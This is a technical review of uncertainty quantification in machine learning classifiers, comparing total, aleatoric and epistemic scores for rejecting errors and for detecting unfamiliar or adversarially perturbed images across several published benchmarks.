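Chow's rule gives a single rejection threshold, while most experiments measure the whole risk-coverage curve. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) proved in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that the same ordering of inputs is best for both. The expected area under the curve is smallest when the classifier answers inputs in order of expected loss, lowest first.

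The proof uses the weight of each input in the area. Suppose there are three inputs. At a coverage of one third the classifier answers only the least uncertain input, at two thirds it answers two, and at full coverage it answers all three. The input it answers first is included in the average loss at every coverage, so it has the largest weight, 0.61. The second has a weight of 0.28 and the third 0.11. If the expected losses are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, answering in that order gives an area of 0.08, and the reverse order gives 0.33. For any number of inputs, the weights decrease from the first input answered to the last, so answering inputs in order of increasing expected loss gives the smallest area.

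Total uncertainty is the classifier's own estimate of its expected loss, so the best available score is total uncertainty computed with the same loss function as the evaluation. An epistemic score leaves out part of the expected loss, whichever loss function it uses. Hofman and colleagues therefore question the common practice of judging epistemic scores by how well they reject errors.

### Random forests on forest cover and poker hands

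They tested the theorem on two tabular datasets. The task in Covertype is to predict the type of forest on a plot of land from map data such as elevation, and the task in Poker Hand is to predict the rank of a five-card hand. The classifier was a random forest of 20 decision trees, with each tree treated as one posterior sample. They built total, aleatoric and epistemic scores from 0/1 loss, log loss and Brier loss (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label). They then rejected a growing share of 10,000 test inputs, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the results over three runs.

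The table shows the error rate on answered inputs, averaged over all coverage levels. Lower is better.

| Dataset | Loss behind the score | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 0/1 | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| Covertype | Brier | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.266 |
| Covertype | Log | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.276 |
| Poker Hand | 0/1 | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.193 |
| Poker Hand | Brier | 0.159 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
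| Poker Hand | Log | 0.171 | 0.233 | 0.224 |

Total uncertainty is best in every row. It was also best in all twelve rows of the same kind for log loss and Brier loss, although its smallest lead, 0.942 against 0.945 on Covertype, is much smaller than the variation between runs. In the log rows, which use the most common pair of scores, replacing predictive entropy with mutual information raised the average error rate from 23.4% to 27.6% on Covertype and from 17.1% to 22.4% on Poker Hand.

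The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of uncertainty. On Covertype, changing the total score from log loss to 0/1 loss lowered the error rate by three percentage points, about the same as the advantage of total over epistemic uncertainty under 0/1 loss. Predictive entropy, which is the total score under log loss, had an error rate of 0.234, while the epistemic score under 0/1 loss had 0.233. Comparing only those two would have shown a tie and left out the total score under 0/1 loss, which did better than both.

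Matching the score's loss to the evaluation's mattered much less when the evaluation used log loss. Total uncertainty scores built from log loss and from Brier loss then performed almost equally well on both datasets (0.916 and 0.915 on Covertype, 0.736 and 0.734 on Poker Hand).

Aleatoric uncertainty was better than epistemic uncertainty for rejecting errors on Covertype but worse on Poker Hand. Tree depth may explain the difference. The Covertype trees had a maximum depth of five, so each one sorted the data into a few large groups of mixed classes and made hedged predictions. The Poker Hand trees had a maximum depth of twenty, which allows for small groups, confident predictions and more disagreement between trees.

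Total uncertainty rejected errors better than epistemic uncertainty even on Poker Hand, which is a hard case for it because the cards fully determine the rank of a hand. The labels therefore have no noise, so every error is avoidable and true risk equals true regret. The epistemic score measures only disagreement between trees. If all the trees make uncertain predictions for lack of data, the uncertainty they share counts as aleatoric.

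### Photographs, familiar and unfamiliar

The result also holds for modern image classifiers. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) proposes an ensemble that needs little extra memory. The method splits each weight matrix of a pretrained network into directions and a strength for each direction. All members share the directions, and each learns its own strengths. The paper compares a four-member ensemble of this kind with an ordinary four-member deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

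The table gives the accuracy on answered images, in percent, and the area under the risk-coverage curve, for which lower is better.

| Ensemble | Score | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Highest averaged probability | 90.3 | 94.2 | 97.1 | 0.028 |
| Deep | Mutual information | 89.0 | 92.4 | 95.4 | 0.034 |
| Singular value | Highest averaged probability | 90.6 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 0.028 |
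| Singular value | Mutual information | 89.4 | 92.6 | 95.1 | 0.035 |

With 10,000 test images and 70% coverage, the deep ensemble makes about 200 errors when it rejects on its highest averaged probability and about 320 when it rejects on mutual information. These figures come from a single run, but the gap is similar for both ensembles and at every coverage. Part of the gap may come from the difference in loss rather than from mutual information leaving out aleatoric uncertainty, because the highest probability matches 0/1 loss and mutual information matches log loss. A comparison with predictive entropy would separate the two effects.

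Turkoglu and colleagues' results give little support to their further claim that mutual information is the more informative score for out-of-distribution inputs. They used CIFAR-10 photographs as these inputs. For the deep ensemble, the AUROC was 0.825 with mutual information and 0.819 with predictive entropy. For the singular value ensemble, it was higher with predictive entropy (0.839) than with mutual information (0.827).

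Mutual information also did best at this task in the experiments by Hofman and colleagues, but they compared it only with other epistemic scores, not with total uncertainty. For a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.860, against 0.852 for the Brier version of epistemic uncertainty and 0.762 for the 0/1 version. An epistemic score is a reasonable choice for spotting unfamiliar inputs, but neither experiment shows a clear advantage over total uncertainty.

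### What rejection loses without the aleatoric part

Ordinary errors come from ambiguity as well as ignorance. Suppose a classifier faces 1,000 inputs of three kinds:

- 900 clear inputs, on which the posterior samples nearly agree and 1% of answers are wrong
- 60 ambiguous inputs, on which every sample gives the same even odds
- 40 unfamiliar inputs, on which the samples confidently disagree and the average is again even odds

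If the classifier answers every input, it makes about 9 errors on the clear inputs, 30 on the ambiguous ones and 20 on the unfamiliar ones, an error rate of 5.9%. If it can reject 100 inputs and chooses those with the highest total uncertainty, it rejects all the ambiguous and unfamiliar ones, and the error rate on the inputs it still answers falls to 1%.

Rejecting by epistemic uncertainty also removes the 40 unfamiliar inputs. But epistemic uncertainty is exactly zero for the ambiguous inputs, so the other 60 rejections fall on clear inputs, where the samples differ slightly. The error rate falls only to 4.3%. Stricter thresholds raise it again, because the classifier rejects more clear inputs and keeps all the ambiguous ones. At 50% coverage, the error rate is 6.9%, higher than with no rejection.

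Real classifiers rarely behave this badly, because posterior samples also tend to disagree on images that people find hard. How much ignoring ambiguity harms error rejection therefore depends on how strongly ambiguity and epistemic uncertainty are correlated in the data.

### Measuring regret with repeated human labels

Measuring this requires estimating the true label probabilities, but ordinary datasets give only one label per input. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used datasets in which several people had labelled each image. The main one, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 40 of 50 people label an image "cat", the researchers take the true probability of "cat" to be 0.8. They can then compute the true risk and regret of any prediction and check how well a score ranks the images by either.

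They did this for fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, dropout and variational inference. They rescaled the area under each curve so that 0 is the best possible ordering and 1 is a random one. The table shows three of the methods.

| Method | Loss | Risk: epistemic score | Risk: total score | Regret: epistemic score | Regret: total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Log | 0.495 | 0.461 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
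| Dropout (10% of units) | Log | 0.573 | 0.532 | 0.540 | 0.501 |
| Variational inference | Log | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.375 | 0.360 |
| Deep ensemble | 0/1 | 0.616 | 0.275 | 0.347 | 0.066 |
| Dropout (10% of units) | 0/1 | 0.922 | 0.336 | 0.868 | 0.100 |
| Variational inference | 0/1 | 0.293 | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.121 |

Testing fourteen methods under three losses gives 42 comparisons between the total and epistemic scores. The total score ordered images by risk better in 36 of them and tied to three decimals in the other six. It also ordered images by regret better in 36, tied in five and did worse in one. In that one case, which used the Brier score and an ensemble whose members share most of their layers, the epistemic score did slightly better (0.186, against 0.193 for the total score).

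These comparisons are not independent, since they all use the same test images. Some of the margins are also within the variation between training runs. The deep ensemble's advantage of 0.028 at ranking inputs by regret under log loss is about twice that variation. But if epistemic scores were better at identifying regret, they should have done better in far more than one comparison in 42.

The gaps are widest under 0/1 loss because the epistemic score is then exactly zero whenever all the samples predict the same class. This happens for most images in CIFAR-10, where most of these networks are over 90% accurate. The score cannot rank images that all score zero, so much of the ordering is random. For dropout the result is close to that of a random ordering, 0.922 for risk and 0.868 for regret.

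Under log loss, the natural posterior network's epistemic score was worse than random. This method uses a single network to estimate how much evidence supports each prediction. It had an ordering regret of 1.858 with its epistemic score and 0.468 with its total score. A total score gives some protection against a poor epistemic estimate because it does not depend on that estimate alone.

### Why total uncertainty also finds regret

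On CIFAR-10H, the two goals are almost the same, because ordering the test images by true risk gives nearly the same order as ordering them by true regret (rank correlation 0.99). A score that orders images well by risk will therefore also order them well by regret.

This happens partly because the networks were trained on one label per image. Suppose people split evenly over whether a blurry photograph shows a cat or a dog, and such a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. The ambiguity alone accounts for 0.69 nats of log loss, and the network's overconfidence adds 1.61 nats of regret. Overconfidence can add the most regret on ambiguous images, so true ambiguity and true regret rise together, with a correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H.

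A classifier's estimate of ambiguity can also help predict regret. Under log loss, the deep ensemble's aleatoric score alone ranked the images by regret as well as its total score did (both 0.450), and better than its epistemic score did. Mutual information, the epistemic score, leaves out this estimate of ambiguity and relies on disagreement between five networks that may all be overconfident about the same image.

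The regret that Paplhám and colleagues measure also includes errors from poor training or an unsuitable model, which disagreement between posterior samples may not reveal. This makes their test harder for mutual information, but users would face this regret in practice.

### Whether one test predicts another

To check whether the method with the best epistemic score on one task is also best on others, Paplhám and colleagues ranked the methods by epistemic score on each task and compared the rankings. They also ran the tests on APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs with several guesses of each person's age, and on eight smaller image collections with repeated labels, in fields such as microscopy and plankton. The table shows the rank correlation between the regret ranking and each of the others. For the smaller collections, it gives the median over five, because the regret ranking changed too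 much between training runs on the other three.

| Task | CIFAR-10H | APPA-REAL | Smaller collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting by risk | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Detecting similar but unfamiliar images | 0.18 | 0.64 | – |
| Detecting very different images | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Choosing images to label | 0.18 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

The low values on CIFAR-10H aren't due to chance, because two training runs gave regret rankings that correlated at 0.93. Detecting unfamiliar images and ordering regret favor different methods. On the smaller collections, a method that scores images by how unusual their internal features are had the highest average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, 0.921, but came fourteenth of fifteen at ordering regret. Success at detecting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that a score will reject errors or avoidable losses.

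### When the epistemic score should win

Epistemic uncertainty should be the better basis for rejection when three conditions hold. The user must care about regret more than about errors. True risk and true regret must rank the inputs differently, which requires many ambiguous inputs that the classifier predicts as well as possible. And the epistemic estimate must be accurate enough to distinguish those inputs from those the classifier hasn't learned to predict well.

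Paplhám and colleagues produced the second condition by changing the training labels. On the smaller collections, they trained one set of networks on a single label per image and another on the full spread of human labels, which teaches a network to report even odds when people disagree. Training on the full spread lowered the median share of risk that was regret from 59% to 37%, and the median correlation between risk and regret from 0.95 to 0.76. The correlation fell to about 0.5 on Pig and Treeversity#6.

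They did not publish a direct comparison of total and epistemic scores for those two collections, but they did measure whether having separate estimates helps, using a metric they call the Pareto gap. The optimal weighted sums of true aleatoric and true epistemic uncertainty give the best achievable combinations of coverage, risk and regret. The Pareto gap is the average distance from those combinations to the nearest ones a method can reach with its own estimates, counting only the quantities on which the method is worse. It is 0 for a perfect method and 1 for a random ordering.

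If a method's epistemic and aleatoric estimates carried different information, some weighted sum of them should have a much smaller gap than either estimate or their total. But in the median over methods, the best weighted sum had a gap only 6% smaller than the best single score on CIFAR-10H, 4% smaller on Pig and 9% smaller on Treeversity#6. Gaps of 0.40 on Pig and 0.28 on Treeversity#6 remained. The researchers chose the weights on the test images, so even these gains are optimistic.

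The weighted sum seems to offer a large benefit on one collection, QualityMRI, where its median gap was 38% smaller than that of the best single score. Regret was only 5% of the risk there, and the correlation between the two was 0.12. However, each test set had only about 60 images, so a search over hundreds of weightings could have found a good one by luck, and the regret rankings from two training runs were unrelated.

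Epistemic uncertainty still shows its clearest advantage in Franc and Paplham's simulated regressions, where the learner had the correct model and knew the noise level. A real demonstration would need a large dataset with repeated labels, a classifier that estimates ambiguity accurately, and epistemic estimates that measure something other than ambiguity.

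## Do the usual estimates separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty?

The standard estimates usually separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty poorly. In trained image classifiers, the two estimates rank inputs similarly. Part of this similarity may be real, because networks tend to err on images that people also find ambiguous. The rest comes from flaws in the estimates, which typically rely on a few similar networks.

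The overlap matters because, at a fixed coverage, only the order of the scores determines which inputs a classifier rejects. If the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked all inputs identically, their sum would too, so rejecting on total or epistemic uncertainty would remove the same inputs. Rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the inputs, with 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. Two scores that follow a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.78 still order a random pair of inputs differently 21% of the time. At 0.99, this falls to 4%.

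### Nineteen methods on two image sets

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested nineteen ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and eighteen of them on ImageNet. Twelve of these, including dropout and deep ensembles, produce a distribution over predictions, so the entropy decomposition can split their total uncertainty. On ImageNet, every method started from the same kind of pretrained network, and the results cover five training runs.

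The rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Corrupting the images lowered the correlation only slightly on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10, even though corruption should raise epistemic uncertainty in particular and so weaken the correlation.

Each type of estimate also did well at the other's supposed task. On ImageNet, aleatoric estimates were almost always better than epistemic ones at detecting corrupted images, and epistemic estimates were good at predicting which images people label differently. The scores were highly correlated but not interchangeable. For deep ensembles, epistemic scores were among the worst at telling wrong answers from right ones, but for a method that predicts each input's noise level, they did as well as total uncertainty.

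One pair of scores, the entropy of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis score, was nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.15. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. However, Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on the same corruptions it had to detect, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruptions one level stronger. It was also poor at finding errors on ordinary images, so it is not a substitute for total or epistemic uncertainty in a rejection rule.

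### Whether the true quantities move together

Mucsányi and colleagues attribute the correlation between the two estimates to the decomposition rather than the data. To check this, they replaced the aleatoric estimate with the variation in human labels for each image and correlated that with each method's epistemic uncertainty. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They consider this much correlation unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, which raises epistemic uncertainty about them. On this view, any correlation above that level is a failure of the estimates.

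Paplhám and colleagues reply that a high correlation between the two estimates may reflect a real correlation between the quantities. They found a correlation of 0.87 between true ambiguity and true regret on CIFAR-10H, and correlations of up to 0.62 on their smaller collections. If a network errs mostly on ambiguous images, correct estimates of the two quantities will also be correlated.

The two groups' figures differ partly because they define epistemic uncertainty differently. Mucsányi and colleagues define it as the spread of the sampled predictions around their centre, while Paplhám and colleagues include all avoidable loss, even errors that every sampled network makes. Mucsányi and colleagues measured these shared errors separately and found that they correlated with ambiguity at above 0.59 for every method on CIFAR-10. They concluded that separating shared errors from ambiguity on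 that dataset may be impossible with any estimator.

The limit of 0.45 may also be too low. Variation in human labels is hard to predict, and on ImageNet even the best score for each method mostly had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with it. An epistemic score that reaches 0.45 therefore tracks ambiguity about as well as the scores researchers chose for that purpose.

A high correlation between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence by itself that they fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A better test is whether using both estimates improves decisions when the true quantities differ. Combining them helped little on the two collections where Paplhám and colleagues could test this. That result supports the practical conclusion of Mucsányi and colleagues, but not their argument from correlation.

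### What mutual information measures

Even with a perfect posterior, mutual information might be the wrong measure. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that mutual information does not behave as a measure of ignorance should. The table illustrates the problem with four beliefs about a coin's unknown probability of heads, with uncertainties in bits.

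| Belief about the probability of heads | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Either 0.40 or 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Either 0.79 or 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The first row is the usual way to represent knowing nothing about the coin. The second row describes someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails. That person knows more, but their epistemic uncertainty is the highest possible, compared with only 0.28 for complete ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge. They also object that mutual information depends on where the hypotheses lie. In the last two rows, the candidate values are equally far apart, but epistemic uncertainty is three times as high for the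 pair near 1.

Mutual information can be defended as the expected regret under log loss, and the table is correct on that reading. Someone who knows nothing about the coin gives heads a probability of 50%. Learning the true probability would reduce their expected log loss by only 0.28 bits, because many of the possible coins are close to fair and would remain hard to predict. If they knew that the coin had either two heads or two tails, learning which would reduce it by a full bit. Mutual information is the right quantity if the aim is to avoid regret, and the objection is mostly to calling it ignorance.

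If a classifier has no information about an input and its posterior looks like the first row, most of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. A threshold of 0.5 bits on epistemic uncertainty would then accept the input, while the same threshold on total uncertainty would reject it.

Wimmer and colleagues also object to the aleatoric estimate, which averages over the model's current posterior and so is unreliable when the model has had little training data. They trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The amount of noise in the images doesn't depend on how many are used for training, so they expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards a fixed value. In three of four cases it started high and fell. In another test, they shrank the images to 3×3 pixels. Accuracy collapsed, but epistemic uncertainty mostly stayed low. This result is weaker evidence against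 the estimates, because so few pixels may not contain enough information to identify the class, and the resulting uncertainty would be aleatoric.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat mutual information as an estimate of how much the predictive entropy would fall if the learner saw unlimited new data. The estimate can be far off even when the inference is exact and the model is correct. With the belief in the first row of the table, mutual information is 0.28 bits whichever coin is being flipped. Yet unlimited flips would not reduce the entropy at all if the coin is fair, and would reduce it by a full bit if the coin has two heads. The estimate is right only on average over the coins the learner considers possible. In simple simulations, the error shrank as the number of observations grew from 1 to 1,000.

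Mutual information works well for choosing which data to label. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest this is because it tracks epistemic uncertainty less closely than it tracks how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters. That does not help a rejection rule, which depends on the likely loss on the current input. Total uncertainty estimates this expected loss, but it also has no general guarantee of accuracy. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend testing any such score against real outcomes before trusting it.

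### Where the estimates go wrong

Real classifiers also introduce approximation errors. Dropout and variational samples tend to cluster around one solution, and Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues argue in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) that deep ensembles miss other solutions too. Training first picks up the most predictive features because they reduce the loss fastest, so separately trained networks tend to rely on the same ones. In a small synthetic problem, neither dropout nor an ensemble found a network that predicted a particular class at a test point, although such networks exist and fit the training data well. Ensembles are still better than most other methods. Gillis and Trappenberg report that methods covering several solutions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

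Varying only the last layer restricts disagreement further, because all the samples share the same internal features and differ only in how they weight them. Schweighofer and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty to tell wrong answers from right ones on ImageNet. An ensemble of retrained last layers had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.780 for an ensemble of complete networks of different sizes. The low score is probably because training a last layer on fixed features is a convex problem, so separate runs approach the same solution. Dropout before the last layer, which makes the samples differ at random, reached 0.796.

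The estimate also depends on the number of samples, and Wimmer and colleagues note that deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members. Suppose 5% of the posterior confidently assigns an input to class B and the rest confidently assigns it to class A. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.29 bits. If we draw five random samples, there is a 77% chance that they all predict A, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 0.72 bits. The estimate of total uncertainty has the same error here, because there is no aleatoric uncertainty.

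On confident inputs, however, the epistemic estimate is much less reliable than the total one, because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. Suppose the posterior samples give one class an average probability of 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Total uncertainty is then 0.14 bits, and epistemic uncertainty is less than 0.004 bits. With five samples, the typical sampling error is about 18% for total uncertainty and 70% for epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic error is larger because it depends on the spread of the samples, which is harder to estimate from five values than their average. The two entropies being subtracted must also come from the same samples. Otherwise their errors would not cancel, and the error in the total alone would be about seven times the epistemic uncertainty.

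This noise makes the ranking of confident inputs unreliable. Assuming independent errors, if one input has twice the true epistemic uncertainty of another, the two will be ranked in the wrong order about a quarter of the time with five samples and about a sixth of the time with ten. The noise makes little difference to a classifier that rejects only its few most uncertain inputs. It matters more for a rule meant to catch confident mistakes, because those mistakes fall in this part of the ranking.

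More samples do not help if the model family is wrong. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is curved, but the model allows only straight lines. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on one line and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, but the model still misclassifies inputs that fall between the line and the curve. Paplhám and colleagues cite Jiménez and colleagues (2026), who retrained models on many datasets drawn from a known process. The uncertainty estimates captured only part of the variation between the trained models and none of their shared error.

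### Searching for networks that disagree

Schweighofer and colleagues propose a method, QUAM, that looks for the missing networks directly. It starts from one trained network and searches for others that fit the training data about as well but predict something different for the input in question. They call these networks "adversarial models". Unlike an adversarial attack, QUAM keeps the input fixed and changes the network.

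For an input x, the search works as follows:

1. Record the original network's average training loss, L₀, and choose a small allowance γ by which other networks may exceed it.
2. Pick a class k and start from the original parameters.
3. Adjust the parameters θ to minimise −log p(k | x, θ) + c · (L(θ) − L₀ − γ), where L(θ) is the average training loss. The first term pushes the prediction for x towards class k, and the second penalises a poor fit to the training data.
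4. Increase the weight c and minimise again, several times, so that the fit matters more in each round.
5. Repeat the search for the other classes.
6. Give each network found along the way a weight that is larger the better it fits the training data. The epistemic score is the weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the original prediction and theirs.

The score is high when networks that fit well predict different classes. It differs slightly from mutual information because it compares the other networks with one given network rather than with the averaged prediction.

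On a two-class toy problem, QUAM matched the epistemic uncertainty from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more closely than dropout or ensembles did, especially far from the class boundary. The table shows its results on ImageNet, where Schweighofer and colleagues searched only over the last layer. The first three rows are AUROCs, and the last is accuracy on the answered images, averaged over coverage.

| Task | Entropy of one network | Last-layer dropout | Ensemble of full networks | QUAM |
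|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar objects | 0.626 | 0.680 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| Detecting natural photos that fool classifiers | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Detecting wrong answers | 0.867 | 0.796 | 0.780 | 0.904 |
| Rejecting uncertain images | 0.958 | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.969 |

The entropy of a single network was better than dropout or the ensemble at both error-related tasks, which fits the earlier evidence that epistemic scores are worse at rejecting errors. QUAM was the only epistemic score that beat it. QUAM also did far better than the ensemble of retrained last layers (0.904 against 0.657 at detecting wrong answers), although both vary only the last layer. So how a method finds its networks can matter more than how many layers it varies. These results don't show that QUAM's epistemic score is better than a total score, because the comparison leaves out the sum of the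 QUAM score and the network's entropy.

QUAM has to run a new search for every input, with up to 1,000 classes to try on ImageNet. Schweighofer and colleagues report that running QUAM on both sets of unusual photographs took less computation than training one more ensemble member. But an ensemble is trained only once, while the computation for QUAM's searches grows with the number of inputs. The reported gains come from QUAM's developers, and the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues did not include the method.

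## Why was epistemic uncertainty expected to reveal adversarial inputs?

Researchers expected epistemic uncertainty to reveal adversarial inputs because they thought attacks move images into regions away from the training data, where posterior samples should disagree. Ordinary attacks do produce images outside the region of natural images, but often only slightly outside it. The early results could also be explained by uncertainty peaking near the boundary between two classes and falling once an attack pushes the image well past it.

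### The off-manifold argument

A greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space with 784 dimensions, one per pixel. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Real digits differ in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and the shape of a loop, so they lie on or near a thin, curved surface called the data manifold. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The training images lie on or near the manifold.
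2. An attack changes pixels in ways that natural variation does not, so it moves the image off the manifold.
3. The training data do not constrain the classifier there, so networks that agree on the training images can give different outputs.
4. Posterior samples therefore disagree about the attacked image, and its mutual information is high.

On this view, uncertainty is a proxy for distance from the manifold. Smith and Gal prefer it to measuring the distance directly because pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look, and because density models of natural images are hard to scale.

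There is good evidence for the second step. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and distortions. Because they knew the generating process, they could search for the valid image closest to each attacked one. This was almost always the original, so the attacks had moved the images nearly at right angles to the manifold. They found the same on real handwriting, using a rough approximation of the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites a geometric argument for the same conclusion, based on how many directions lead off the manifold.

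Total uncertainty includes the epistemic part, so it should also rise off the manifold. Smith and Gal argue for leaving out the aleatoric part because it causes false alarms on ambiguous images.

### Three detectors from 2017

Three papers tested uncertainty as a way to detect adversarial inputs before anyone had studied which measure of uncertainty to use. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) started from the off-manifold argument. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) used attacks to test a new way of training dropout networks. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) compared four kinds of Bayesian neural network.

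| Paper | Uncertainty score | Attacks | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | Variance of the softmax probabilities over 50 dropout samples (epistemic) | FGSM, two versions of BIM, and two attacks that alter few pixels | MNIST, CIFAR-10, house numbers |
| Li and Gal | Predictive entropy over 10 dropout samples (total) | FGSM, and an iterative attack towards the class "0" | MNIST |
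| Rawat and colleagues | Mutual information, predictive entropy, and the share of samples that disagree with the majority | FGSM | MNIST |

Feinman and colleagues found that most attacks made the classifier more uncertain about an image. Excluding one version of BIM, uncertainty rose for 92% to 99% of attacked MNIST digits and 75% to 94% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. Their full detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. But it combined the dropout variance with an estimate of how densely training images surround the input in the network's last hidden layer, and they trained it on attacked images. These AUROCs therefore don't measure how well uncertainty works alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) soon described an attack that defeats detection by dropout variance.

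In Li and Gal's test, an ordinary network confidently mislabelled attacked digits that still looked like a 7, while dropout networks were uncertain about them. The iterative attack gradually turned digits into zeros, and by the time a dropout network was confident in "0", the image looked like a zero. This early success is often credited to epistemic uncertainty, but Li and Gal report using predictive entropy, which measures total uncertainty. Smith and Gal later listed the score as expected entropy, which would make it an aleatoric measure.

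Rawat and colleagues also found that total and epistemic scores both rose as the attack grew stronger, which gives no reason to prefer either. Random noise had a similar effect, and they concluded that the networks treat attacked digits as far from the training data. But some of the attacks could change the images a lot. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey square, and both Rawat and colleagues and Li and Gal tested attacks of that size. One of the four networks also gave highly confident predictions for two types of random noise that resemble no digit, although such images should be among the easiest to recognise as unfamiliar.

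### Why variance behaves like mutual information

Smith and Gal wanted to explain why the variance score had worked, since it seemed ad hoc. They showed that it approximates mutual information. Let p be the probability that one posterior sample gives to a class and p̄ its average over the samples. Mutual information is then

I = Σ [ average of (p log p) − p̄ log p̄ ]

where the sum runs over the classes. When p is close to 1, log p is approximately p − 1, so p log p is approximately p² − p. The average of p is p̄, so the linear terms cancel and leave

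I ≈ Σ [ average of p² − p̄² ]

This is the variance of each class's probability, added up over the classes.

The approximation is rough for small probabilities, which every confident prediction gives to the other classes. A more accurate version expands around p̄ and divides each class's variance by 2p̄, so disagreement about an unlikely class counts for more. Variance and mutual information can therefore rank inputs differently. With two classes, sampled probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 for one class have a variance of 0.0001 and mutual information of 0.0027 nats. Samples of 0.52 and 0.48 have four times the variance but less than a third of the mutual information.

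Softmax variance measures epistemic uncertainty even without the approximation. Its sum over the classes equals the expected regret under Brier loss, just as mutual information equals the expected regret under log loss.

### Blending two digits

Smith and Gal blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways to check that mutual information is high for unnatural images but not for merely ambiguous ones. First, they averaged the pixels, which superimposes the two digits and gives an image that nobody would write. Second, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Decoding codes between those of two digits gives a series of plausible digits that gradually change from one into the other.

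Predictive entropy rose along both paths wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the autoencoder's path but peaked clearly along the pixel path. The same difference appeared in 3,000 blends halfway between digits of different classes, where mutual information separated the autoencoder blends from the pixel blends and entropy did not.

These results support the claim about false alarms. If the autoencoder's blends are good examples of ambiguous handwriting, a detector based on entropy would flag them and one based on mutual information would not. The results are weaker evidence about attacks, because a pixel blend is far from both originals and looks wrong to anyone, while an attacked digit is close to its original. Smith and Gal also mapped both scores across the autoencoder's codes and found large regions far from the training data where entropy was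 high but mutual information was low. A detector based on mutual information would miss images from those regions that one based on entropy would reject.

### A classifier with no adversarial inputs

In a companion paper, the same two researchers asked how good a classifier's uncertainty would have to be to rule out adversarial inputs altogether. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that two conditions are enough. They count an input as adversarial only if the classifier is confident about it, so an uncertain mistake does not qualify. Suppose there are two classes, no ambiguous training images, and "confident" means a probability above 90%. The conditions are then:

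- **Fit and invariance.** Every posterior sample gives probability 1 to the right label of each training image, and also of every version of it produced by a change that preserves the label, such as a small shift.
- **Rising uncertainty.** Mutual information exceeds 0.47 bits everywhere except in small regions around those images. This is the entropy of a 90% prediction.

In the proof, the classifier's output changes continuously with the image, so each training image has a small region around it in which the classifier gives the right label a probability above 90%. No change within that region can flip the prediction. Outside all these regions, mutual information is above 0.47 bits. Entropy is at least as high, so neither class can have a probability above 90%. Every input therefore gets either a confident prediction that matches the label of a nearby training image or an unconfident prediction.

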